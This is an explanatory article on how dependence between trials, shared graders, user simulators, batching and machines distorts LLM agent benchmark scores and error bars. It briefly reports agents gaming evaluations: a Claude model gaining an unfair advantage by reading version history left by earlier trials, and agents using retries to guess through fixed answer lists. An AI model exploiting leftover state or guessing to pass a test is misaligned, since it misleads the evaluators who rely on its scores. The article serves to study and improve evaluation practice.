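# Reliability of LLM agent evaluations when results depend on one another

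## What an evaluation assumes when it treats tasks as isolated

A language-model agent is a language model plus software, called the harness, that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. The model calls a tool, such as a file editor or a web browser, reads the result, and acts again. Developers and researchers measure agents by counting how many problems in a set the agents solve. They often publish this score with an error bar, and they usually compute both as if each problem were a separate experiment.

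Agent tasks are often not isolated. An agent edits files, writes notes and continues a conversation, so one task can affect the next. Even tasks that don't directly affect each other may share a server, a grader or source material. When results depend on one another, the score may not match the performance users will get, and the error bar may be much too small.

### One coding agent, 400 issues

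An evaluation might give a coding agent 400 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from several software repositories. Each issue is a task, meaning a problem with defined inputs and a success criterion, and each attempt at an issue is a trial. After each trial, a grader records a success or a failure. In this case, the grader is a program that runs the repository's tests. These terms roughly follow *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The guide also distinguishes what an agent writes from what it achieves. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

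A session is a stretch of work, covering one or more tasks, during which the harness keeps the agent's conversation history. A reset returns the conversation, files, memory and environment to a clean starting state. In an isolated evaluation, every trial starts after a reset. In a sequential evaluation, the agent works through several tasks in one session without a reset between them.

Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, ran a close counterpart of the 400-issue example both with and without a reset. They arranged 420 issues from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from 11 code repositories, into 11 sessions of up to 40 issues each. In the runs without a reset, the conversation and the agent's home directory carried over from issue to issue, but the repository went back to the correct starting version every time. "Without a reset" can therefore mean a partial reset, and a reader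 needs to know which parts of the state survived. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), which gives agents a series of research tasks, lists what its resets remove: the transcript, files, code and execution state of every earlier task.

A missed reset can greatly distort an evaluation's results. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a case in which the grader altered the state it was grading and nothing restored it, which raised the recorded success rate from 65.5% to 94.3%. The correction lowered each agent's score by between 24 and 34 points and changed the order at the top of the ranking, so the evaluators could not have repaired the scores by subtracting a constant.

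### Two meanings of reliability

Agent reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that two agents can have the same average success rate even if one fails predictably on certain tasks and the other fails at random. One of their measures, outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task.

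Score reliability is a property of the measurement, namely how closely the score would repeat if someone ran the evaluation again. The idea comes from educational testing. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) describes reliability as the consistency of scores over replications of a measurement procedure, and adds that no definition of a replication is correct for all purposes. The investigator therefore has to decide which conditions may vary. For the coding agent, running the evaluation again could mean new trials on the same 400 issues, a new set of 400 issues, or the same issues in another order within a session.

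A score can be very reliable even when the agent it describes is very unreliable. Suppose that, on a set of 400 issues, an erratic agent has an even chance of solving each one, while a split agent always solves the same 200 and never solves the other 200. Both average 50%. If an evaluator runs the erratic agent 100 times on each issue, with a full reset each time and no shared disturbance, the 40,000 trials estimate its average on those issues with a standard error of a quarter of a percentage point. Yet a user with one issue to fix still has only a 50% chance that the agent will solve it.

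### The usual formulas, and where independence enters

Three success measures are in common use. Suppose an agent makes n trials at one task and succeeds in c of them. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, which is zero when k is larger than n. The estimates for that task are:

pass@1 = c / n

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. The evaluator averages each measure over all tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the pass@k estimator. Its model solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for simulated customer service, where a second attempt does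 little to help a customer whose order the agent has already mishandled.

If an agent succeeds in three of five trials, nine of the ten possible pairs of trials contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 0.9. Both trials succeed in three of the ten pairs, so pass^2 is 0.3.

An evaluator can count pairs without assuming independence, but needs that assumption to read 0.3 as an estimate of p², the chance that two fresh trials would both succeed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) states that c, the number of successes, must follow a binomial distribution, meaning that all trials at the task are independent and have the same chance p of success. Under that condition, the estimators average exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. The paper leaves dependent executions to future work. Pass@1 averages p whenever each trial has chance p, even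 if the trials are correlated, and only its error bar requires independence.

Dependence between trials can change pass^k and pass@k even when average pass@1 stays the same. Suppose a server is healthy on half of all days and overloaded on the rest, and the agent solves a certain issue with probability 0.9 on a healthy day and 0.1 on an overloaded one. Over many days, pass@1 is 0.5. Trials on separate, unrelated days give a pass^2 of 0.25 and a pass@2 of 0.75. If the evaluator runs all the trials on a single day, the same formulas give a pass^2 of 0.41 and a pass@2 of 0.59 on average. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that for a single task, pass^k equals the single-trial success rate raised to the power k when trials are independent, and that coupling between runs often breaks this equality.

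Results can depart from the power rule without being coupled. Anthropic illustrates the rule with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so passes three trials in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. That is right for one task, but a benchmark average combines tasks of different difficulty. In the retail half of *τ-bench*, GPT-4o solved about 61% of tasks in a single trial. If its chance had been 61% on every task, it would have passed eight trials in a row about 2% of the time, but Yao and colleagues measured about 25%. Differences in difficulty are probably enough to explain the gap, since the agent keeps passing the easy tasks.

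Pass@k raises a further problem for agents in live applications. In code generation, an evaluator can run each candidate program separately and discard the failures. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) argues that an agent's run changes the state of the application, so a second attempt does not face the same task unless the application is reset.

The error bar on the score has its own independence step. The variance of an average of n results is

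(sum of the n variances + sum of all the covariances) / n²

where a covariance measures how far two results move together. If the tasks are independent draws, every covariance is zero. For results scored 0 or 1 each variance is p(1 − p), which leaves the ordinary standard error that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for independently drawn questions:

SE = sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)

For 400 issues and a score of 50%, the standard error is sqrt(0.25 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 45% to 55%. The formula sets the sum of the covariances between issues to zero. That sum has 159,600 terms, one for each ordered pair of different issues, compared with 400 variances, so covariances that look negligible individually can still dominate the total variance.

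The n in this formula is the number of tasks, and repeated trials do not increase it when the evaluator wants to generalise beyond the tasks tested. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each, for a total of 400 results. The standard error was 2.5 points when they treated all 400 as separate tasks and 7.3 points when they accounted for there being only 20 tasks.

Whether to generalise is a choice about what counts as a replication. NIST's *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. They need different error bars. The two imaginary agents show why:

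| | Erratic agent | Split agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@3 | 87.5% | 50% |
| pass^3 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Outcome consistency | 0 | 1 |
| Standard error of one run, same 400 issues | 2.5 points | 0 |
| Standard error of one run, new 400 issues | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |

The split agent scores exactly 50% every time it repeats the same issues, so its 2.5 points of uncertainty come entirely from the choice of issues.

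### Common cause and carry-over

Results can become dependent in two ways. The first is a common cause, which affects several results at once without any of them influencing another. For example, if a fire alarm goes off during an exam, everyone in the hall may do worse. The second is carry-over, in which an earlier turn, task or session affects a later result. For example, a student may work out a formula in question 3 and use it again in question 9, which hurts the later answer if the formula is wrong.

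Anthropic warns that several trials can fail from a common cause, such as a test machine with too little memory. It also reports carry-over in some internal evaluations, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. Carry-over can also do harm. In one session that Froger and colleagues ran in a simulated smartphone environment, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts but stopped at 130 records. The script stayed on disk, and the agent reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts.

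Carry-over between trials and causes shared across trials call for different remedies. A full reset between trials removes carry-over, but it does not fix an overloaded server, a faulty grader or a set of issues that all depend on the same library, so isolated trials are not necessarily independent. Carry-over runs from earlier tasks to later ones, so changing the order of the tasks can change the results, whereas a memory limit that applies throughout a run affects the tasks in it regardless of order. The two can look alike on a score sheet, because either a corrupted file or a temporary server problem could produce a string of failures in one session.

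A common cause that comes and goes leaves the long-run average score correct but makes the error bar on any one run too narrow. Carry-over from one task to the next can shift the average itself, because the agent no longer meets each task under the conditions the evaluator intended.

### Three quantities an evaluator may want

Once sessions can hold more than one task, "the success rate" is ambiguous. An evaluator may want any of these:

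- the success rate in a fresh session, averaged over tasks;
- the success rate at the t-th task of a continuing session, averaged over the tasks and histories that could lead up to that point;
- the chance that a whole session goes well, for example that the agent solves every task in it.

A developer who opens a new session for each bug needs to know the agent's success rate in a fresh session. Someone who keeps one assistant running all week cares about its success rate on the thirtieth task, and a firm that hands over ten linked jobs overnight may care only whether all ten are done correctly.

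The same agent and tasks can give three different answers. Suppose an agent solves 90% of issues in a fresh session and then works through sessions of ten:

| What happens within a session | Fresh session | Tenth issue | All ten solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues do not affect one another and share no cause | 90% | 90% | 35% |
| The result on the opening issue repeats for the other nine | 90% | 90% | 90% |
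| The chance falls by 2 points with each issue, with no other link | 90% | 72% | 12% |

An isolated evaluation would give 90% in every row. To use that figure for the tenth issue, the evaluator must assume that carry-over does not change the average. To get the 35% by raising 0.9 to the tenth power, the evaluator must also assume that results within a session are independent, which rules out common causes too.

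Measured differences are smaller than those in this invented table. Froger and colleagues tested three models on SWE-Bench Pro, and in isolation all three scored between 50.4% and 53.8%. In continuing sessions, GPT-5.4's average fell by only 0.2 points, while DeepSeek v4 Pro's fell by between 5.3 and 6.3 points in each of the study's three settings. These averages pool all positions in a session, so they do not give the success rate at any particular position.

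GPT-5.4 was less consistent on SWE-Bench Pro even though it solved about as many issues overall. Its pass^3, the share of issues solved in all three runs, fell by 7.6 points. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because it comes from only 11 sessions run three times each, but pass^k fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and setting. Pass^3 follows one issue across three separate sessions rather than all the issues within one, so it does not measure the chance that a whole session goes well.

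## Dependence built into the task set and its grading

Some of the links between results that remain after a full reset come from the choice of tasks and graders, so they exist before any agent starts work.

### Tasks drawn from one source

Miller groups questions into clusters by how they entered the benchmark. A cluster is a group of questions whose results an evaluator expects to resemble one another, such as the questions a reading-comprehension test asks about one passage. In MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, a cluster is one problem in all its translations. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 clusters, and MGSM has 2,500 questions but only 250 clusters. Miller assumes that the clusters are independent draws, even though the questions inside them are not. He recommends reporting the number of clusters as well as the number of questions, because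 an error bar that accounts for clustering can be about three times as wide as one that doesn't.

Agent benchmarks also contain groups of related tasks. The 420 SWE-Bench Pro issues that Froger and colleagues used come from only 11 repositories, and an agent that cannot get one repository's tests to run may fail most of the issues from that repository. In a simulated smartphone, many tasks may use the same person's contacts and payment accounts, so an oddity in those accounts affects all of those tasks.

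*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox-Bench, a benchmark of 507 tasks at five fictional firms: a shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consultancy. Each firm has about 100 tasks, which share an operating policy and a set of tools. The hotel policy is 3,684 words long, and an agent that misreads one clause may fail every task it governs. Results vary widely by firm. For example, Kimi-K3 succeeded in 82% of its trials at the shop and 41% at the bank.

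Li and colleagues compute confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks, keeping all 20 trials of a task together. This accounts for the similarity between trials of the same task, but it treats two hotel tasks as no more alike than a hotel task and an insurance task. That is reasonable for estimating how an agent would do on other tasks at these five firms, but an estimate of how it would do at another firm rests on a sample of only five firms.

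### Ten subtasks and one mistake

Results depend on one another more strongly when one task needs another's output. In a job of ten subtasks, for example, each may use the result of the one before. If the agent does the first correctly but makes a mistake in the second, the remaining eight also come out wrong because their inputs were wrong, and one error is scored as nine failures.

An evaluator could score this job in three ways:

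| Scoring rule | This run | Agent that is 90% accurate | Agent that is 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By subtask: share of the ten that come out right | 10% | 58.6% | 76.2% |
| By chain: all ten must come out right | 0% | 34.9% | 59.9% |
| By subtask, given correct inputs | 90% | 90% | 95% |

The 90% in the last row for this run assumes that the agent would have done the other eight subtasks correctly given correct inputs. The two right-hand columns give long-run averages, assuming that the agent has a fixed chance q of doing any subtask correctly from correct inputs, that its mistakes are otherwise independent, and that a failure always makes every later subtask fail. The chain score is then q¹⁰, and the subtask score is (q + q² + … + q¹⁰) / 10.

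The same two agents are 5 points apart under one scoring rule and 25 under another. Scoring by subtask also makes the penalty depend on where a mistake occurs. An agent loses 90 points for a mistake in the second subtask and 10 for one in the tenth.

Someone who will only use the finished product needs the chain score. A developer looking for the agent's weak steps needs the score given correct inputs. This score takes the most work to obtain, because the evaluator must prepare a correct starting point for every subtask. It also doesn't test whether the agent can notice and repair its own earlier mistakes, which is part of the job in a real project. The plain subtask score gives credit for partial progress, but it depends on the layout of the chain as well as the agent's skill.

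The plain subtask score also needs a wider error bar than it would if the subtasks were independent. With the 90% agent, 40 such chains produce 400 subtask results, and the formula for independent tasks gives a standard error of about 2.5 points. Under the assumptions above, the true standard error is about 6 points.

### How software benchmarks count inherited damage

*SWE-Chain* (2026) has coding agents upgrade nine Python packages through successive releases, with 155 upgrades across 12 chains. Each upgrade starts from the agent's own code from the previous upgrade. The agent opens a new session for each upgrade, so it keeps its code but not its conversation.

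At each step, the grader runs the new release's tests on the agent's code from before and after the upgrade. The required tests are those that fail on the official old version and pass on the official new one. The resolving rate is the share of required tests that the agent's new code passes. Any other test that the agent's code passed before the upgrade and fails after it is a regression. Precision is the number of required tests passed, divided by that number plus the number of regressions.

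Under these rules, a regression counts once, at the step where it appears. If the agent never repairs it, the test fails both before and after the next upgrade, and neither formula includes such tests. The regression can still lower the agent's score again later if it blocks a new requirement, because a required test that fails counts against the agent whatever the reason.

A single fault can also stop many tests from running, for example when a test file cannot import a function that the agent has renamed. *SWE-Chain* therefore gives the agent an error report and one chance to repair such faults. Across nine combinations of model and harness, the repair raised average precision from 54.0% to 65.4% and the average resolving rate from 39.7% to 44.8%. A small number of faults probably caused much of the apparent damage before the repair. The agent gets no chance to repair a failed build, which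 ends the whole chain.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 98 milestones from seven repositories. A milestone is a group of code changes that together deliver one piece of functionality. The agent works through a repository's milestones in one continuing session on one copy of the code. A milestone counts as resolved only if all its required tests pass and all the tests of existing behaviour still pass. One unrepaired regression can therefore prevent many successive milestones from counting as resolved, whereas *SWE-Chain* would count the same regression once.

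Deng and colleagues also report a more lenient score, which combines the share of required tests that the agent fixed with a precision measure. Frontier models scored over 80% when each milestone started from the correct version of the code, but the best score was 38% when agents had to build on their own work. On the scikit-learn repository, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

Inherited bad code probably causes much of this gap, but the comparison does not isolate its effect, because the continuing session also carries a long conversation, which may help or hurt. The annotators also revised the task descriptions until strong agents typically scored 80% to 90% from correct starting points, so the higher figure partly reflects how they built the benchmark.

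Deng and colleagues give more direct evidence from Claude Opus 4.6. Whenever a test broke, they tracked it through later milestones until the agent repaired it or the run ended. Inherited failures and tests that could no longer run made up a growing share of the problems as the work went on. Across models, agents kept delivering new features at a nearly steady rate while their precision levelled off. This pattern fits an accumulation of old faults better than a general loss of ability.

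### Subtasks behind a gate

Some evaluations let an agent attempt a subtask only after it has passed an earlier one. A strict gate keeps bad inputs out of later subtasks, but it leaves some subtasks unattempted, and the evaluator has to decide how to score them. Counting them as failures again lets one mistake produce nine failures, while leaving them out means the later results come only from sessions in which the agent had already done well.

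Suppose that half of all sessions use clean data, on which the agent never fails, and half use messy data, on which it has a 50% chance of passing each subtask. A failed subtask ends the session. The agent passes the first subtask in 75% of sessions. It passes the second in 83% of the sessions that reach it, and the tenth in 99.9% of the sessions that reach it. The pass rate rises because nearly all the messy sessions have ended by then, not because the agent improves as it works.

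Benchmarks in practice often use less strict gates. In *SWE-Milestone*, a milestone opens once the agent has submitted the milestones it depends on, even if they fail their tests. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) has 97 bioinformatics tasks with 662 linked subtasks, and the agent receives the subtasks of each task one at a time in a single session. In the gated mode, the agent is told that an answer has failed if it scores below 0.7 out of 1. After three failed attempts, the session moves on with the workspace restored to the agent's best attempt.

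The gate raised the average score of every combination of model and harness by 0.09 to 0.13. But agents reached 0.7 within three attempts on only 22% to 34% of subtasks, so they often carried poor answers into later work. These percentages exclude 177 subtasks with a fixed list of possible answers, because agents tended to use the retries to guess through the list. This feedback also makes attempts at the same subtask dependent, because an agent making a second attempt knows its first answer was wrong.

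Shaked and Nagisetty found that every combination scored lower on subtasks that build on earlier ones. They did not supply correct inputs for those subtasks, so wrong inputs, greater difficulty or both could explain the lower scores. They averaged the three runs of each task into one score and computed the error bars from the 97 task scores, so linked subtasks were not counted as separate observations.

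### One simulated user and one judge

Tasks with no output in common can still share the software that talks to the agent and grades it. In Thinkingbox-Bench, the same GPT-5.4-mini model simulates the user in every conversation with every agent. Each task supplies a fixed opening request and a private list of facts that the simulated user may reveal when asked. After the opening request, the model writes up to ten more messages.

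The same model, GPT-5.4-mini, also grades part of the results in 30 of the 507 tasks. It checks the agent's closing message against a written criterion, such as whether the agent avoided revealing a hotel's confidential classification. In all 507 tasks, a program compares the final database with the one that a correct solution would leave. A trial succeeds only if it passes every check.

Suppose the judge misreads the criterion in 10 of those 30 tasks and rejects good answers. An agent that would otherwise have passed them loses 10 tasks out of 507, or about 2 percentage points. If the judge makes the same mistake in every trial, the agent fails all 20 trials of each of those tasks. Another 20 trials would reproduce the error, so the score would look very repeatable.

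The simulator can affect many more tasks. Suppose an evaluator picks J simulators at random from the many that could play the user, and divides N trials equally among them. If the tasks stay the same and nothing else links the trials, the variance of the agent's average score is roughly

σ_s² / J + σ² / N

where σ_s is the typical shift in the score from one simulator to another and σ is the spread of a single result around its expected value. More trials shrink only the second term. Li and colleagues ran 10,140 trials per agent, which at a success rate of 60% leaves at most 0.5 points of uncertainty from the second term. If simulators typically shift the score by 4 points, the total is 4.03 points. Doubling the number of trials lowers it to 4.01, and splitting the original trials between two simulators lowers it to about 2.9.

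The 4-point figure is hypothetical, but measured shifts are similar or larger. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that a GPT-4o agent's success rate on retail tasks differed by nearly 9 points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 played the user. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), an unchanged GPT-5.5 agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 across simulators. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* therefore treats the simulator as part of the measuring apparatus.

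A shared simulator can make comparisons unfair if it shifts some agents' scores more than others. An audit by Li and colleagues gives some reason to suspect that it does. Two language models checked 19,390 of the simulator's messages and flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory statements. The rate was 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B and 23.9% in conversations with GPT-5.2. These rates are rough, since two human reviewers agreed with only about half of the 60 flagged messages they were shown. The reviewers did not check the rates for individual agents, and the audit did not measure how much the flagged messages changed the scores. The simulator's influence is also limited, because it wrote nothing after the fixed opening request in 5,843 of the 15,000 conversations sampled.

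Task scores do not reliably reveal a poor simulator. The most common simulator fault in *UserProxyBench* was giving the agent information too early, which changed the pass rate by only about 4 points on average. Straying from the user's goal was rarer but lowered the pass rate by about 52 points. In one domain, the agent scored 0.947 with each of two simulators, though the simulators' own quality scores were 0.474 and 0.737.

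Existing checks on simulators can miss even deliberate bias. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered simulated users so that they gave one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the four sets of simulator metrics tested detected it.

Using several simulators helps only to the extent that their quirks differ. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from *τ-bench*. The simulators behaved more uniformly than the people, gave more information at the start, and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. Averaging over all 31 would reduce the effect of individual models' quirks on the score, but not the effect of this shared cooperativeness. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent will do with real customers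 therefore needs some trials with people.

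## Dependence created by running tasks in batches

Even unrelated tasks with a sound grader can give linked results if their trials share a prompt, a model server or a machine.

### Several problems in one prompt

An evaluator can save money by putting several problems into one prompt and asking the model to answer them in turn. The shared prompt is then a common cause of all the answers. The model reads every problem before it writes anything, so a later problem can affect the answer to an earlier one. Each answer also becomes part of the text the model reads before writing the next, so earlier answers can affect later ones.

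*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) isolates the effect of a model's earlier answer on how it treats a later question. The experimenters ask a model two yes/no questions about one subject, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. They force the first answer to be "Yes" in one conversation and "No" in another, and keep everything else identical. Any difference in how the model treats the second question must come from the first answer. The design uses successive turns of a conversation, but an evaluator could adapt it to answers within one response.

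Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *REST*, joined between two and twelve benchmark questions into each prompt and tested 34 models. They rotated the questions so that each one appeared once in every position. DeepSeek-R1 lost nothing on easy questions and a great deal on hard ones:

| Benchmark | One question per prompt | Several per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.2% | 96.2% |
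| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 97.0% | 92.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 81.7% | 52.5% |

Models did better on questions near the start of a prompt. DeepSeek-R1 often concentrated on the first question and left others unanswered. Raising the output limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made almost no difference, so the limit is probably not the main cause. Models also scored higher when the easy questions came first, perhaps because a hard opening question leads to long reasoning that interferes with later answers.

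Putting several questions in one prompt can also change how models compare. Two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, scored 93.0% and 94.6% on MATH500 with one question per prompt, but 66.8% and 89.0% with several. A score from shared prompts partly measures the ability to handle several problems at once, so it cannot replace a score from isolated trials.

*Reasoning Under Constraint* (Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect. With 15 questions per prompt, the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 on 13 benchmarks rose from 75.0% to 78.2%, and the models wrote 76% fewer reasoning tokens. When DeepSeek-R1 had only one question, it sometimes kept rechecking a correct answer until the request timed out, which counted as a failure. It also followed useful patterns in the other answers in a batch. On a task about the last letters of words,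 it added a stray space to one answer when given the question alone, but used the right format when given similar questions together.

Difficulty explains only part of the disagreement between the two studies. Pan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell on GPQA, while Srivastava and colleagues found that it rose from 80% to 91% on a sample of 100 GPQA questions. SciTab alone accounts for more than a third of DeepSeek-R1's average gain. Accuracy on that benchmark rose from 71% to 97%, with similar increases at 5 and 10 questions per prompt, so the gain is probably real but not typical.

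Srivastava and colleagues treated each model's 1,300 answers as independent when computing error bars, but at 15 questions per prompt, the answers came from only about 90 prompts. If a model settles on a good or bad approach early in a prompt and keeps using it, the true uncertainty is larger than the error bars show.

Grouping unrelated questions in a prompt may reduce the interference, but the evidence is mixed. In one test in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), asking a decision model two related questions together instead of separately changed 11.1% of its answers, while adding an irrelevant question changed 0.4%. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) reports a different pattern for 22 models that answer questions about images. Earlier questions about the same image made 14.4% of otherwise correct answers wrong, compared with 28.3% for earlier questions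 about another image. Earlier questions also corrected some wrong answers, so the average score can change little even when many individual answers change.

Random shuffling can also hide order effects. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave 16 models up to 2,000 simple items and asked for one combined answer, such as the number of positive film reviews. Success declined slightly up to about 100 items and then collapsed, and reshuffling the items made little difference. The collapse does not prove that the items interfered with one another, because even if mistakes were independent, a model with 99.9% accuracy on each item would get all 2,000 right only 14% of the time.

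In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), the same researchers then sorted the items and asked models which of two labels was more common. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 points between its best and worst order, and models generally did best when the items with the more common label came first. Both studies grade one combined answer rather than separate tasks. Still, similar averages across random orders do not show that listing tasks by repository or difficulty is harmless.

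### Other requests on the same server

Separate prompts can end up in the same batch, because a server processes requests from many users together to use its hardware efficiently. The batch can change what a model writes, even though no text passes between the requests. This happens even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

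*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains how rounding can change the text a model writes. The programs that do a model's arithmetic split long sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the rounding. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same prompt can produce slightly different token probabilities at different times. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns the same results, so Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the differences come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

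The company asked a Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City.

Batch-invariant computation adds up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needed this treatment forced its whole batch through slower programs, which cut the server's output by 56%. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) have since reduced the extra time per output token to between 4% and 17%, while the built-in deterministic modes of two common serving systems took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. Outputs match only within one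 fixed set-up, so a different model of processor can still change them.

Server batching makes results depend on one another only if it pushes several of them in the same direction. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that batches of 16, 32 and 64 requests disturbed a small model's calculations in statistically identical ways. Requests in one batch may therefore share a rounding pattern, which would be a common cause of changes in their results. However, the pattern can change an answer only where the two leading tokens have almost equal scores. In one test of 32,640 steps, the batch changed the top token 62 times, always at such a near tie. The pattern will probably help some answers and harm others, so most of its effect should cancel in an average.

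Xin and colleagues got results that fit this account when they ran a Qwen3 model on 1,319 school mathematics problems under three server loads. The model's wording changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, but the number of correct answers stayed between 1,236 and 1,240. At this scale, server batching seems to add noise to results without making them depend on one another.

The noise can be large on small benchmarks. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) tested models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME24 had a standard deviation of 9 points in a common 16-bit number format but did not vary in a more precise 32-bit format.

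AIME24 has only 30 questions, so independent changes to their results could produce a standard deviation of up to sqrt(0.25 / 30), or 9.1 points. Independent changes could also produce the standard deviation of 1.0 point on MATH500's 500 questions. Rounding need not have moved many questions in the same direction to produce either figure, although 12 set-ups are too few to rule out that it did.

Above temperature 0, the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and the batch can alter those probabilities too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds the largest shifts for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but describes them as unlikely to explain differences between models' benchmark scores.

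Removing this noise can mislead an evaluator who wants to measure agent reliability. At temperature 0, with batch-invariant computation and an unchanging environment, 20 trials of a task are identical, so they provide no more information than one. An agent that succeeds half the time under ordinary conditions could then record 20 successes out of 20. To measure how consistently it succeeds in practice, the evaluator has to include the variation in conditions that users encounter.

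### Shared machines

A coding agent needs a machine to install software and run tests. Evaluators usually put each trial in a container, a separate workspace with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical tasks such as compiling software, under six resource settings. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same.

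In the strictest setting, each container got exactly the recommended resources, and the system shut it down if it used more, even for a moment. The loosest setting had no resource limit.

| Resource limit | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

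Raising resources to three times the recommended amount reduced crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Going from there to no limit cut infrastructure errors by another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points, so fewer crashes cannot account for all of that rise. The extra resources also let the agent use approaches that had not worked before. On one task, for example, some models began by installing large data-science packages, which used up a small memory allowance before they had written any of the solution. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of software issues, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

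A fixed memory limit shifts the overall score of an evaluation. A second run with the same limit reproduces the shift, so the usual error bar does not reveal it. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched.

Crashes that stop several trials at once make the score less repeatable. Suppose an agent would succeed in all 100 trials of an evaluation, but each trial has a 5% chance of being lost to a crash. If the trials crash independently, the number of points lost has a standard deviation of sqrt(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2. If instead ten machines run ten trials each and a crash stops every trial on a machine, the number of crashed machines has a standard deviation of sqrt(10 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.69. Each crash removes ten points, so the standard deviation of the points lost is about 6.9.

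| | Trials crash separately | Whole machines crash |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 5 points | 5 points |
| Standard deviation of the loss | 2.2 points | 6.9 points |
| Chance of no loss | 0.6% | 60% |
| Chance of losing 20 points or more | Less than one in a million | 8.6% |

When whole machines crash, more than half of runs show no sign of a problem, so an evaluator who does only one run will probably miss it.

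Evaluators can make such crashes easier to spot by recording which machine ran each trial and spreading related tasks over several machines. If one machine runs every issue from a repository, its crash can look like the agent's inability to work on that repository. Rerunning the lost trials is fair when the agent had no part in the fault. If the agent caused the crash by using too much memory, a rerun gives it another attempt that other agents may not get.

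Server load can also make results depend on one another by delaying responses. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy. They did not measure the effect, but trials run in the same busy hour could fail together if delays make agents run out of time. The engineers suggest running an evaluation at several times of day and on several days.

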